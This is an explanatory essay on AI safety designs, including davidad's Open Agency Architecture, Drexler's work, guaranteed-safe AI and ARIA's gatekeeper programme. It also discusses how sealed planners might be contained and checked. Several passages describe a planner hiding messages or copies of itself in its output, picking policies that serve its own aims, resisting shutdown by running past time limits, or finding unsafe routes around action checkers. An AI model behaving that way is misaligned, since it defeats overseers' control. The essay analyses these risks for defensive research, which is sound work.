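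Because other companies were racing to build powerful AI, Conjecture withheld most of the technical details, which made the design hard to assess. One commenter complained that the design was so disconnected from other safety work that it would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Another considered the large difference from other approaches an advantage.

By December 2024 the company was presenting its work as "cognitive software", meaning programs for tasks one could write on a sheet of paper and give to an intern. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) compared AI development unfavourably with work on an old Oracle database whose code nobody fully understood. Oracle's engineers had to run millions of tests after each change, but they could test parts of the code separately, which developers of a neural network can't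 do because they don't know what its parts do.

They also connected transparency with responsibility. If a programmer adds a line to a social network's code that makes posts by an ethnic minority less visible, a court can find the line and the person who wrote it, but if a neural network learns to do the same, the company can blame "The Algorithm". Readable messages between components would not help much, because the bias could be inside one component whose inputs and outputs all look normal.

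Leahy and Alfour made Cognitive Emulation the last of five phases in their plan, after new infrastructure, a language for writing cognitive programs and two stages of scaling up. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. This left the most demanding part of the plan without its main developer, but it is weak evidence about whether the design could work, since companies close for many reasons.

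### Moving knowledge out of the model

In *Large Knowledge Models*, Drexler (2025) later proposed moving knowledge out of a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and into separate stores. Each item in a store can have its sources attached, which isn't possible for each fact in a language model's weights. People could also add, correct or delete an item without retraining the model.

This would help the charity when a paper turns out to be fraudulent. Suppose the planner's conclusion that a compound is safe for the liver is based on three papers, and a journal retracts one of them. The store's operators could find all the conclusions that depended on the retracted paper and work them out again. With an ordinary language model, nobody can reliably tell which conclusions came from that paper.

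However, Drexler wants the items in the store to be embeddings rather than sentences. An embedding is a list of perhaps a thousand or more numbers that represents meaning in a form language models can use directly. He argues that embeddings can express more than text, and that converting ideas into words and back loses some of their meaning each time. Embeddings would also let AI systems refine complex ideas gradually and represent doubt or disagreement more precisely.

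People could therefore trace where a conclusion came from more easily than they could read the conclusion itself. They would need a language model to translate it into words, and the translation might leave something out. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists as one of Drexler's insights that knowledge in AI could move away from black-box neural networks. The knowledge could be stored outside those networks, but its format would still come from them. In davidad's architecture, by contrast, AI services build models of the world that people are meant to understand.

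In the open agency post, Drexler reassured readers that plans "are not Transformer activations" (a Transformer is the kind of network behind most language models). In 2025 he wanted to store knowledge in much the same form as those activations, and cited recent work in which models also reason in that form instead of in words. These positions are in some tension, though he can consistently keep plans in English and knowledge in numbers. But if the charity's plan depends on item 48,213 in the store, the board understands that part of the plan only as well as it understands the item. If planners also reason in numbers, monitors lose the written reasoning that revealed complicated misbehaviour in the experiments by Emmons and colleagues.

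A separate store would not show how a planner uses what it finds, either. The planner might look up the liver results without using them. It would also have information from its own training, so the log of its lookups would be an incomplete record of the information available to it.

Drexler does not mention CAIS in the essay, so the link between them is their shared author. He described a goal and pointed to precursors, chiefly language models that search for outside documents before answering. He was confident that the pieces could fit together, and expected many competing stores instead of a single dominant one. The charity could then compare two stores' conclusions about the same compound, although stores built from the same papers could share their errors.

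### Structured transparency between institutions

In July 2024, Drexler wrote in his online newsletter, *AI Prospects*, about "structured transparency" as a way to improve security, privacy and international cooperation. The term refers to arrangements that let one party learn agreed facts about another without seeing everything else. It does not mean readable AI plans, though it may sound as if it does. Drexler says the building blocks come from cryptography, secure software, sensors and the design of institutions, and that together they could greatly reduce the conflict between security and privacy. He hopes better-organised knowledge will help people understand the idea.

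For example, two countries might agree to limit their missiles. Each wants proof that the other is keeping to the limit, but neither wants to reveal where its missiles are. Sealed sensors could report only the total. Likewise, a regulator might confirm, without seeing anyone's medical records, that every patient in the charity's trial signed a consent form.

None of this requires anyone to understand how an AI system reasons. The sensors could give a correct count even if an opaque AI system had planned where to put the missiles. Conversely, the charity's board might understand its planner perfectly while the regulator learned nothing about it. Structured transparency could let the charity prove to the regulator that its planner had passed a particular safety test without revealing the confidential drug data used in the test. If the test were poor, though, the proof would be weak evidence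 that the planner was safe.

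## How did the Open Agency Architecture add formal checking?

A board can misjudge even an honest plan in clear English, and a plan for something much larger than a drug trial may be too complicated for anyone to follow. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Davidad (2023) hopes that people can instead check two simpler things: a description of how the world works and a statement of what must not happen. A computer would then prove that the plan is consistent with both. Davidad argues that scientific principles and requirements are usually far simpler than engineering blueprints.

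This idea is the core of the Open Agency Architecture, which he had published in December 2022. It was meant to end the "acute risk period", roughly the years when somebody could build an AI system that causes a global catastrophe, without creating worse dangers. Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023), which davidad proofread, gives the fullest explanation.

### From a world model to a policy

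Davidad had much bigger jobs in mind, but a small example shows how the parts work together. Suppose the charity's worm drug is ready for production, and the charity wants an AI system to run the reactor that makes it.

| Part | What it does | In the charity's factory |
|---|---|---|
| Modellers | Language models close to human ability write a formal world model, and people check it | Equations for how the reactor heats up and how vapour spreads |
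| Elicitors | Language models help people state what they want in the terms of the world model | A rule that no vapour may reach the packing hall |
| Planner | Learns by trial and reward, inside the world model, until it has a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) | A policy for when to heat, cool and stop |
| Checker | Tries to prove a limit on the probability that the policy breaks a rule | A proof, or a rejection |
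| Stakeholders | Examine the policies that pass, and bargain over which to use | Managers, workers and neighbours compare a fast policy with a cautious one |
| Executors | Carry out the policy within time limits | An agent that controls the cooling valve for one minute |

The world model is by far the largest part. Kolly and Segerie compare it to a mixture of Google Earth and two video games, and expect it to contain rival models wherever scientists disagree. It also has to work at several scales. It needs the laws of chemistry when a robot is doing a chemistry experiment, in case of an explosion, but can usually leave them out when the robot is sweeping the floor. People would check the model line by line, using software that records each edit and who approved it.

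Some of the elicitors look for situations that satisfy every rule but would still make people unhappy. One might point out that venting the reactor's vapour towards the school next door would keep it out of the packing hall, and the charity would then add the school to its rules. Davidad wants people to settle all questions of value at this stage, with AI assistants no smarter than themselves, in the style of Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation. The planner may be far more intelligent, but the only argument people accept from it is that a particular policy meets this specification in this world model.

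### A limit that holds in the worst case

Engineers rarely know the exact probability of a failure. Suppose the chance that a batch in the reactor overheats so badly that workers must throw it away depends on how a new kind of seal ages. Tests on similar seals put this probability between 0.1% and 0.3%, and nobody has good grounds for choosing a figure within that range.

One approach is to assign a probability to each possible figure and take the average. Davidad wanted the checker to use a credal set instead, which is a set of probability distributions for cases where people can't trust any single one. If C is the credal set and L is the highest acceptable risk, the requirement is

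P(harm) ≤ L for every distribution P in C.

A policy therefore has to pass under the least favourable distribution. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) contrasts this kind of requirement with ordinary testing, which covers only the situations testers try.

The charity plans to run 100 batches and will accept a 20% chance of losing at least one. If the batches are independent, the risk over the whole run is

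- 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% at the lowest estimate,
- 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18% at the middle estimate,
- 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26% at the highest estimate.

The policy meets the limit at the middle estimate but not in the worst case, so the checker rejects it. Someone who instead averaged the risk, treating 0.1% and 0.3% as equally likely, would get 17.7% and accept the policy. They would still accept it if they gave 0.3% a 60% chance of being right.

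The charity can test more seals, and the policy passes if the tests show that the risk per batch is at most 0.22%. The charity can also shorten the run to 74 batches, which lowers the worst-case risk to 19.9%. But the checker can't assume that batches fail independently just because that makes the calculation easier. If the engineers know only that each batch, taken alone, has at most a 0.3% chance of failing, the risk over 100 batches could be as high as 30%. This would happen if no two batches ever failed in the same run.

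The result depends heavily on who decides what goes into the set. If a cautious engineer includes seals that fail 5% of the time, the worst-case risk over 100 batches is 99.4%, and the reactor never starts. If nobody thinks of a faulty shipment whose seals fail 1% of the time, the true risk may be 63% while the proof shows less than 20%. Kolly and Segerie accept that the method handles known uncertainties that are hard to quantify, but not possibilities that nobody has considered.

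Davidad planned to use infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and make decisions with such sets. In 2023 Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation that used the theory, and they reported a claim by Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who helped develop it, that only three people in the world fully understood it. This is a difficulty for a design whose safety depends on experts from every field checking the world model.

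### Why the prover need not be honest

Davidad did not expect existing methods to find proofs for large systems, so he wanted powerful AI to guide the search. This would not require trusting an AI system that nobody understands, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding it. For example, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication, even if they don't trust the person who found the numbers.

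For the reactor, the prover could supply a formula that scores every situation. Let r be the number of batches still to run. A run that has already failed scores 1, and a run that has not failed scores

V(r) = 1 − 0.997ʳ.

If p is the risk in the next batch, the average score after that batch is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × V(r − 1),

which is never more than V(r) as long as p is at most 0.003. The checker only has to confirm this inequality. Since the average score can't rise, the chance of ending with a score of 1 can't be greater than the score at the start. The formula therefore proves that the risk is at most 26% for 100 batches and 19.9% for 74. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and davidad lists one version of it among the kinds of certificate he expects to use.

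This formula is easy to guess. A neural network that controls a real reactor, where temperatures and pressures change continuously, might need a formula that only a superintelligent system could find. A false formula would still fail the inequality somewhere. A weak or deceptive prover can therefore waste time or find nothing, but a correct checker will reject any false statement it submits.

The checker does have to be correct, and the prover must not be able to tamper with it. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad proposes that people verify the checker by hand with a proof assistant such as Lean, so that they don't need an endless series of checkers. He also wants a formally verified computing environment, and cites HACMS, a US defence research programme, as evidence that engineers can build one with enough effort. He would limit how complex a plan can be, to stop the planner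 from hiding messages or a copy of itself in its output.

Even with a perfect checker, the planner's cleverness affects the outcome as well as the speed, because the planner chooses which policy to submit. Thousands of policies might keep the risk below 20%. A planner with aims of its own could submit the one that best serves those aims, with a correct proof, even if that policy is wrong for the charity. For example, if no rule mentions purchases, the policy could buy far too much solvent from one supplier.

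One commenter doubted that such checks were possible even in principle, because a realistic world model has too many possible states. Davidad answered that a checker can group similar states together and give each move between groups a range of probabilities. Smaller groups make the ranges narrower but take more computing. In the reactor example, a finer grouping might lower the top of the range from 0.3% to 0.22%, low enough for the policy to pass. If the ranges stay too wide, the policy is never deployed, which davidad calls "a flop rather than a foom" ("foom" is slang for an AI system's explosive self-improvement).

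### Four assumptions

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| People and AI systems can build a world model that is accurate enough for its predictions about safety to hold in reality, and cheap enough to train a planner in | An inaccurate model lets dangerous policies pass, and an unaffordable one stops the project |
| A list of rules can prevent catastrophe without a full account of human values | A policy obeys every rule and still does terrible harm |
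| Computers can prove useful limits on the risk from very capable policies | No useful policy passes, and people may be tempted to skip the proof |
| Training can produce systems that finish on time and do not try to continue | People may lose the chance to correct a mistake |

The assumption about the world model is the most ambitious. Davidad thought building the model would be one of the largest scientific projects in history, but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. He would leave out physics below the level of quantum chemistry, because a cautious policy would avoid experiments that depend on it. Kolly and Segerie could not say how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to include.

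They take some hope from realistic video games such as *Microsoft Flight Simulator*. But players forgive small errors in a game's physics, while a planner will exploit any error that raises its score. A later commenter found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the collider. Translating knowledge into formal language looks less daunting than it did in 2023, now that teams of Anthropic's AI agents have written a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But mathematics starts from agreed definitions, which we don't have for a factory or an epidemic.

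Davidad defended the assumption about rules with an example from acoustics. You can protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. Many of his rules would similarly protect boundaries, such as the boundary between a person's body and its surroundings. So the system could protect people from violence and pandemics, which come from outside, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Davidad only hoped to find rules that would be safe for a few weeks, until people had something better, but Kolly and Segerie worried about relying on them for decades.

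Manipulation is a harder case than noise. A commenter asked how a formal rule could forbid an AI system from driving everyone effectively insane with propaganda, since distinguishing persuasion from manipulation seems to require a theory of human values or of good reasoning. Davidad replied that the world model should treat people's behaviour as largely unpredictable, which would steer the planner away from trying to influence them. He conceded that someone could deliberately replace this with a detailed model of how people respond to language. His answer to such misuse was international control of computing power.

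To discourage the planner from seeking power, davidad would cap its score at, say, a 98% chance of success, so that it gains nothing from acquiring more resources to reach 99%. He would also penalise it for making the world differ from how it would have been without powerful AI. That penalty could backfire if the world model predicts that the neighbours will drive past the factory at eight every morning, because the planner then has a reason to make sure that they do. To avoid this, davidad again relies on the unpredictability of people. He argues that if the model allows for almost anything the neighbours might do, the best way to limit the difference is to leave them alone. The same commenter asked how he would measure the difference, given that every useful action has countless side effects. This is a serious gap, because the measure must allow useful work without permitting interference.

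Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But the proof must also cover how the network affects its surroundings over time. In 2023, researchers could produce such proofs for trained agents only in simple environments. The commenter who doubted the simulation also doubted that anyone could use the approach to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which seemed to be about the minimum people would want from it.

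davidad uses a time limit in place of a shutdown button, which an agent might have a reason to disable. Suppose an agent controlling a valve earns a point for each second of good control up to 60 seconds, and loses a point for each second it runs after that. It scores 60 if it stops on time and 50 if it runs ten seconds over, so it has no reason to resist stopping. This works only if training produces an agent that behaves the way the scoring rewards. An agent that has learned only to keep the temperature steady may keep running past the limit. A time limit also can't undo what the agent has already done, and a system with a week to act can do a lot of permanent damage.

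### Soares's dilemma

The objection that davidad expected from Nate Soares is one that Soares had first made against Drexler. In July 2022, five months before davidad's post, Soares commented on a series of safety plans by arguing with imaginary versions of the people behind them, and warned that he might be misrepresenting their views. The imaginary Drexler proposes dividing AI into separate services, none of which has goals for the future. Soares replies that either such services will "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and be irrelevant, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

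This is because he expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. A service that passed every test while it was weak might then become dangerous.

Drexler's open agency post dealt with the charge of weakness, though it did not mention Soares by name. Drexler wrote that dividing the labour does not mean dividing the competence, and that very capable models could fill every role. That is a good answer to the claim that services must be too weak, but it also puts a powerful general intelligence inside the planner, which is the other outcome Soares feared. Drexler therefore relies on the planner having no lasting goals, on critics that don't collude with it, and on small steps that people can review. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, these protections could fail when people need them most. Drexler's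 answer is enough if capable models can go on performing bounded tasks without developing goals of their own, but the argument alone can't settle whether they can.

Davidad responds by accepting a dangerous planner and trying to contain it. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he says he wants to limit how people use the power of the underlying AI systems, not the power itself. The planner stays in a sealed computing environment, and people take out only plans that are for bounded tasks and provably meet the safety rules. The planner may have terrible goals, as long as it can act on them only through a policy that meets those rules.

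This is a stronger answer than Drexler's, since it does not depend on the planner's goals. But the same dilemma can arise with the modellers and elicitors, which are supposed to be no smarter than people. If that makes them too weak to write an adequate world model, the planner has nothing reliable to work with. If developers use smarter ones, they could plant subtle errors that people miss.

The policy that comes out of the box raises a similar difficulty. Kolly and Segerie describe this top-level policy as almost like an AGI. It might run for a week and write the goals used to train the narrow agents below it. Proving it safe is much harder than proving something about a reactor with known parts, because the proof would have to cover everything the policy might do in that week, including the behaviour of agents that do not exist when the checker runs.

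Davidad has therefore replaced the problem of giving an AI system good motives with the problems of describing the world, writing sufficient rules and finding a proof. This is progress if people can inspect a world model more easily than a network's motives. That seems likely for a model of a reactor, but much less certain for a model of a whole society. Soares was sceptical that the technical parts would work, but credited davidad with a plan that might be feasible if they did.

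### What it kept from CAIS and what it gave up

Kolly and Segerie write that the architecture's name and many of its high-level ideas came from Drexler. Since davidad proofread their post, it is better evidence that his design descends from Drexler's work than the order of publication is. The architecture keeps CAIS's division into roles, separation of training from use, and bounded tasks. It also keeps the principle that people can use opaque components safely by controlling their outputs. But davidad would require a proof where Drexler would monitor the messages between components.

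Davidad gave up Drexler's gradual path. Drexler had started from how developers already produce AI systems and what those systems do for people. A translation service is useful as soon as it is released, and its developers can improve it a little at a time. Davidad's full design delivers its main benefit only after the world model, the rules and the checker all work together, and building them requires AI close to human level. Kolly and Segerie thought that the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. Davidad's timetable called for an international consortium by 2029. In a new version of *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, Ammann judged timely international agreement on this kind of checking less likely than before.

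Davidad and others tried to recover a gradual path almost at once. In May 2023, *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, by Turan, Collins and colleagues, proposed starting with small tools for decisions such as how to divide a public budget or manage an electricity grid. It listed nine projects, from translating a decision into formal terms to bargaining over the result. In the simplest version, a council of experts would serve as the world model by writing down what they expect each option to lead to.

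For the bargaining, they suggested a method named after the mathematician John Nash. It measures each person's gain from an option relative to what they could expect if one person, picked at random from the group, decided everything. It then selects the option with the largest product of gains. Suppose half of a town wants a playground and the other half a bus shelter, and each half values its own choice at 1 and the other's at 0. A random decision is worth 0.5 to each half on average. A footpath that both halves value at 0.8 gives each a gain of 0.3, for a product of 0.09, so the footpath wins.

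A commenter on davidad's list of problems found a flaw in this method. Suppose one person in a thousand would use a superintelligent system to torture everybody else, who rate that outcome at −10,000. This risk makes the random decision worth about 10 points less to all the others, and they might make ugly concessions to avoid it. The problem doesn't arise with the town budget because nobody can do that much harm with playground money.

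The small tools also leave formal checking largely untested. Turan and colleagues' roadmap includes one project on verified learning but leaves out most of the work on model checking and time limits. Kolly and Segerie had separately suggested a toy version of the architecture in the video game *Super Mario*. About two years later, one of them commented on their post that nobody seemed to have built it, and that the lack of prototypes was the main reason for not recommending such designs to policymakers more often.

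The Gaia Network, proposed in December 2023, goes further towards ordinary services. Its designers imagined a network like the Web, but made up of models of particular places and systems instead of pages. Each model would make predictions, recommend actions and learn from the results, and its owners could use it without waiting for a model of the whole world. A demonstration version assigned a model to each plot of land in farming projects, some of them in Colombia, and shared what each model learned with models of other plots. LessWrong's topic page describes Gaia as related to davidad's architecture but not directly descended from it, which is consistent with the designers having worked on the idea since 2018.

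Gaia does not require formal specifications or worst-case proofs, and its designers argued that formal guarantees based on oversimplified models create false certainty. They would start with ordinary probability estimates and adopt credal sets later, if the tools became available. A Gaia model of the charity's reactor might therefore average over the possible seals, estimate the risk at about 18%, and recommend running all 100 batches.

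## What does guaranteed-safe AI guarantee, and what has been built?

The charity would get opposite advice about its 100 batches from a Gaia model and davidad's checker, but both would include a number to support the advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave a common name and definition to designs that quantify safety. Its 17 authors include Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. At the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley in November 2023, these three and davidad had found out how similar their research plans were.

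### The definition

A guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three parts produce together.

- The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what might happen next. If the charity's reactor is at 90°C and the controller half closes the valve, the model gives the possible temperatures a minute later and how likely they are.
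- The specification states which effects are acceptable. It should express how much risk society will accept, ideally after public discussion.
- The verifier shows that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model must also cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. So the specification determines what the model may leave out. If the charity's only rule is about vapour in the packing hall, the model can leave out the school next door, and the controller still counts as guaranteed safe.

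The definition of guaranteed-safe AI doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system or know how developers trained it. The verifier can prove that a failure will never happen, prove that its probability is below some bound, or give an estimate that would approach a correct bound with enough computing time. The definition also allows guarantees that average over several world models, so it is broader than davidad's design, which requires a worst-case guarantee.

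The paper is linked to Drexler through davidad. In the acknowledgements, davidad alone thanks Drexler for the open agency model, because it separated specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution. Drexler's 2023 post on that model is his only work in the reference list, which omits the 2019 report. The phrase "task-specific AI services" appears once, without a citation. The paper traces the three-part structure itself back to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961.

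### Weak and strong versions

The paper grades the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Levels | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | Level 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | Level 4: a model that somebody has formally verified against the laws of physics |
| Specification | 0 to 7 | Level 2: rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | Level 6: comprehensive safety rules that people have written by hand in a formal language |
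| Verifier | 0 to 10 | Level 1: whatever tests the developers think of | Level 9: a limit that the true probability of failure cannot exceed, according to the world model |

The highest level for world models is to have no world model, because the specification then holds in every possible world. The highest level for specifications covers everything people might want in any situation. A verifier reaches level 10 if people can read and check its proof, as they could with the short formula for the reactor. According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

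A design can mix levels, such as a strong model of its sensors and a weaker model of the people around it. But a high level in one part does not make up for a low level in another. If the charity combined a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model, its proof would be rigorous, but it would be about a simulator that nobody understands.

The paper's eight examples vary in difficulty, and the paper acknowledges that some are much more ambitious than others. One is an AI system that translates programs from the language C into Rust. Its specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. For an AI system that stabilises the climate, the specification is a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem, which is not yet precise.

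### What a proof adds to testing

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system. For example, testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Even simple testing needs a lot of data. The paper suggests that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Testers would need about three million miles without a failure to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in a million miles. And the result might no longer hold if human drivers got used to self-driving cars and became more aggressive around them.

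The charity has the same problem. Its 100-batch run is acceptable if each batch has at most a 0.22% chance of failing. To show this with 95% confidence by running the reactor, it would need about 1,360 batches without a failure. It would have to start again if it changed the policy.

A proof still depends on tests, since the estimate that up to 0.3% of batches will fail came from tests on similar seals. With a proof, the charity can use those results to compare thousands of untried policies without running the reactor, as long as the seals behave as the model predicts.

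### The gatekeeper

Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* estimates that the field employs the equivalent of 10 to 100 full-time people. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where davidad worked, gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems. The agency hoped to provide the kind of safety guarantee people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

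In the charity's factory, the AI controller might propose half-closing the valve for the next minute. The gatekeeper would let the command through only if there was a proof that it met the specification. Otherwise, a simpler controller would take over.

The programme has changed a great deal since it began.

| Area | Plan in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | A language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs | Larger, with £18 million that ARIA had meant for machine learning |
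| Machine learning | One non-profit organisation would get £18 million to develop AI that helps experts write models and trains autonomous systems | Cancelled |
| Applications | A gatekeeper would control an AI system in a critical physical setting, such as an electricity grid | Mainly cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects |

The theory part of the tooling area has funded 22 projects, which together were meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages. *Safeguarded AI*'s list of projects includes one by the infra-Bayesian researcher Vanessa Kosoy and one on the type of formula that bounded the reactor's risk.

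Nine British teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team studied the supply of medicines by interviewing more than 80 people in the industry and building mathematical models of supply chains. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), davidad explained why the machine-learning area was cancelled. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought AI companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway. He had also expected that probably none of the applicants would be good enough to fund. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping work in the area immediately.

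In the applications area, ARIA dropped the planned second round of physical applications, although the first-round projects could finish. ARIA had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to release powerful AI than a general chat service. This assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and davidad moved to an advisory role.

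ARIA says the programme's core mission is still to build mathematical tools for AI, but between 2024 and 2026 its main focus shifted from checking what powerful AI systems do to using them to prove that other software is secure. The new projects include one to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices, though another is about containing AI agents.

The new projects work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks each verified component. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA asks whether AI-written proofs could support an effort as large as the one to fix the millennium bug. Further teams can apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The programme ends in late 2027, and in November 2026 its *Safeguarded AI* page described no finished gatekeeper.

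### Systems that already check actions

Verified software has worked in real machines. In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann points to HACMS, the American defence programme that davidad had cited. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, later became ARIA's chief executive. The programme's verified components, which included seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But the proofs took a lot of skilled labour and covered conventional software, not AI.

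*VeriGuard* (2025) is closer to a gatekeeper for AI agents. It formally checks an agent's policies and actions against safety rules that people set in advance. On three benchmarks, which include attempts to trick an agent or obtain private data, it cut the attack success rate to nearly zero while the agents still completed most of their tasks. Its developers left automating the rule-writing to future research.

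Another system checks the controllers of electricity grids. Grid operators try to make sure that the failure of any one component will not overload the rest, a rule called N-1. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes a way to check whether such a failure would make other components overheat. The check works for any controller, and its statistical guarantee holds even if the fast approximate model it uses is inaccurate. The researchers tested it on public models of grids with 118, 300 and 1,354 connection points. They have not yet tried it with a trained AI controller, and it covers only overheating.

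The results are less encouraging when agents can choose from many actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, 2026) reviews research on checking the actions of language-model agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In another, where agents did tasks such as handling transactions, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

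A checker that considers one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. If the charity's payment system refuses any payment over $400,000, an agent can still spend $800,000 in four payments of $200,000, so the system also has to check the total. Dantas found no system that gave a formal safety guarantee for an agent's whole plan, though davidad's 2022 design requires one.

### What the model leaves out

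The best-known criticism of this approach is that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates this with the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers had formally verified parts of the landing software but had proved nothing about the parachute, the weather or the wiring. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20% of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

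Omissions can matter even in pure software. Dalrymple and colleagues mention verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting the physical hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits in the neighbouring rows flip. Even a correct proof that the program never writes to those rows may not prevent the attack.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by one of the paper's co-authors, answers Dickson and other critics. It argues that a model can be reliable without being exact, as long as it includes everything that could happen. For example, a model that predicts a temperature below 50°C is correct whether the real temperature is 20°C or 49°C. The model can also include things that couldn't happen, but if it allows for too much, it may rule out every useful policy.

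The 2024 paper also suggests counting errors in the model as a risk. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then it is right for all n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The charity's 74-batch run passed with a worst-case risk of 19.9%. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance per batch that something happens outside the model. Over the whole run that adds up to

1 − 0.999⁷⁴ ≈ 7.1%,

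so the total risk could be as high as 27%, which is above the charity's 20% limit. The arithmetic is easy, but no proof can supply the 0.1%. Somebody has to judge how likely it is that the engineers forgot something.

Monitoring can catch some of these errors during use. Suppose the reactor is dangerous above 120°C, and a simple backup controller can always keep it below that if it takes over at 110°C or less. The AI controller can raise the temperature by at most 3°C a minute, and the verifier only has to check the next two minutes. At 103°C, the temperature could reach 109°C in that time, so the AI may continue. At 105°C, it could reach 111°C, so the backup takes over within a minute, at 108°C or less.

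This is a good answer to Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods, provided that the system can return to a safe state, as a reactor can by cooling down. An AI system that has given a terrorist the design of a virus has no safe state to return to, because nobody can take the information back.

A critic commenting under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* welcomed the plan to monitor AI systems during use, but thought a real guarantee would make monitoring unnecessary. This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", which suggests more certainty than the method offers. It is a weaker objection to the design, because the proof depends on the model being right and a monitor can help to check that. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the programme at ARIA, made the related point against Dickson that the approach promises only a limit on the risk,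 not a failure rate of zero.

### Viruses and people

Dickson doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. One of the 2024 paper's examples is a DNA synthesiser that will not make dangerous sequences. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed data about a real body. A multi-year project at Google had mapped only a millionth of a brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

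The co-author replies that nobody needs to predict the illness, because a virus that can't get into human cells can't infect anyone. A computer could instead check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. With 20 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, there would be 60,000 pairs to check. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

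This problem is much easier than simulating a body, which shows that Dickson's standard is too high. But it also shows how easily a model can omit something important. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a flu virus might pass a check that modeled only the proteins. Even this smaller problem is very hard. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared the biology required for such proposals to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He noted that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

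People are harder to model than viruses, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may not be both readable and accurate. They would instead list the ways a person might behave and require the AI system to be safe for all of them. This works for a robot that must not hit anyone, since it can leave enough room whichever way a person steps, but less well for conversation, where almost any reply could lead someone to do something harmful.

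The co-author agrees that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Grids, supply chains and some research are better candidates, because scientists understand them fairly well. Yet the co-author also offers the approach as a way to handle AI systems that could exploit human psychology. A commenter on the same post asked how anyone could write a cautious model of human psychology. If the answer was to restrict such systems to tasks that allow proofs, the commenter wanted to know what share of valuable work those tasks make up.

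The plan is more or less to restrict them, because the AI system, like davidad's planner, would work in a sealed environment. To stop the system from hiding a message in its solution, the co-author would require a proof that no other solution is acceptable. The system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. The same requirement would stop a planner from picking, from thousands of safe policies, the one that serves its own aims. The charity could ask for the cheapest safe policy, with a fixed rule for ties. But the prover would then have to rule out every cheaper policy, which may be much harder than showing that one policy is safe.

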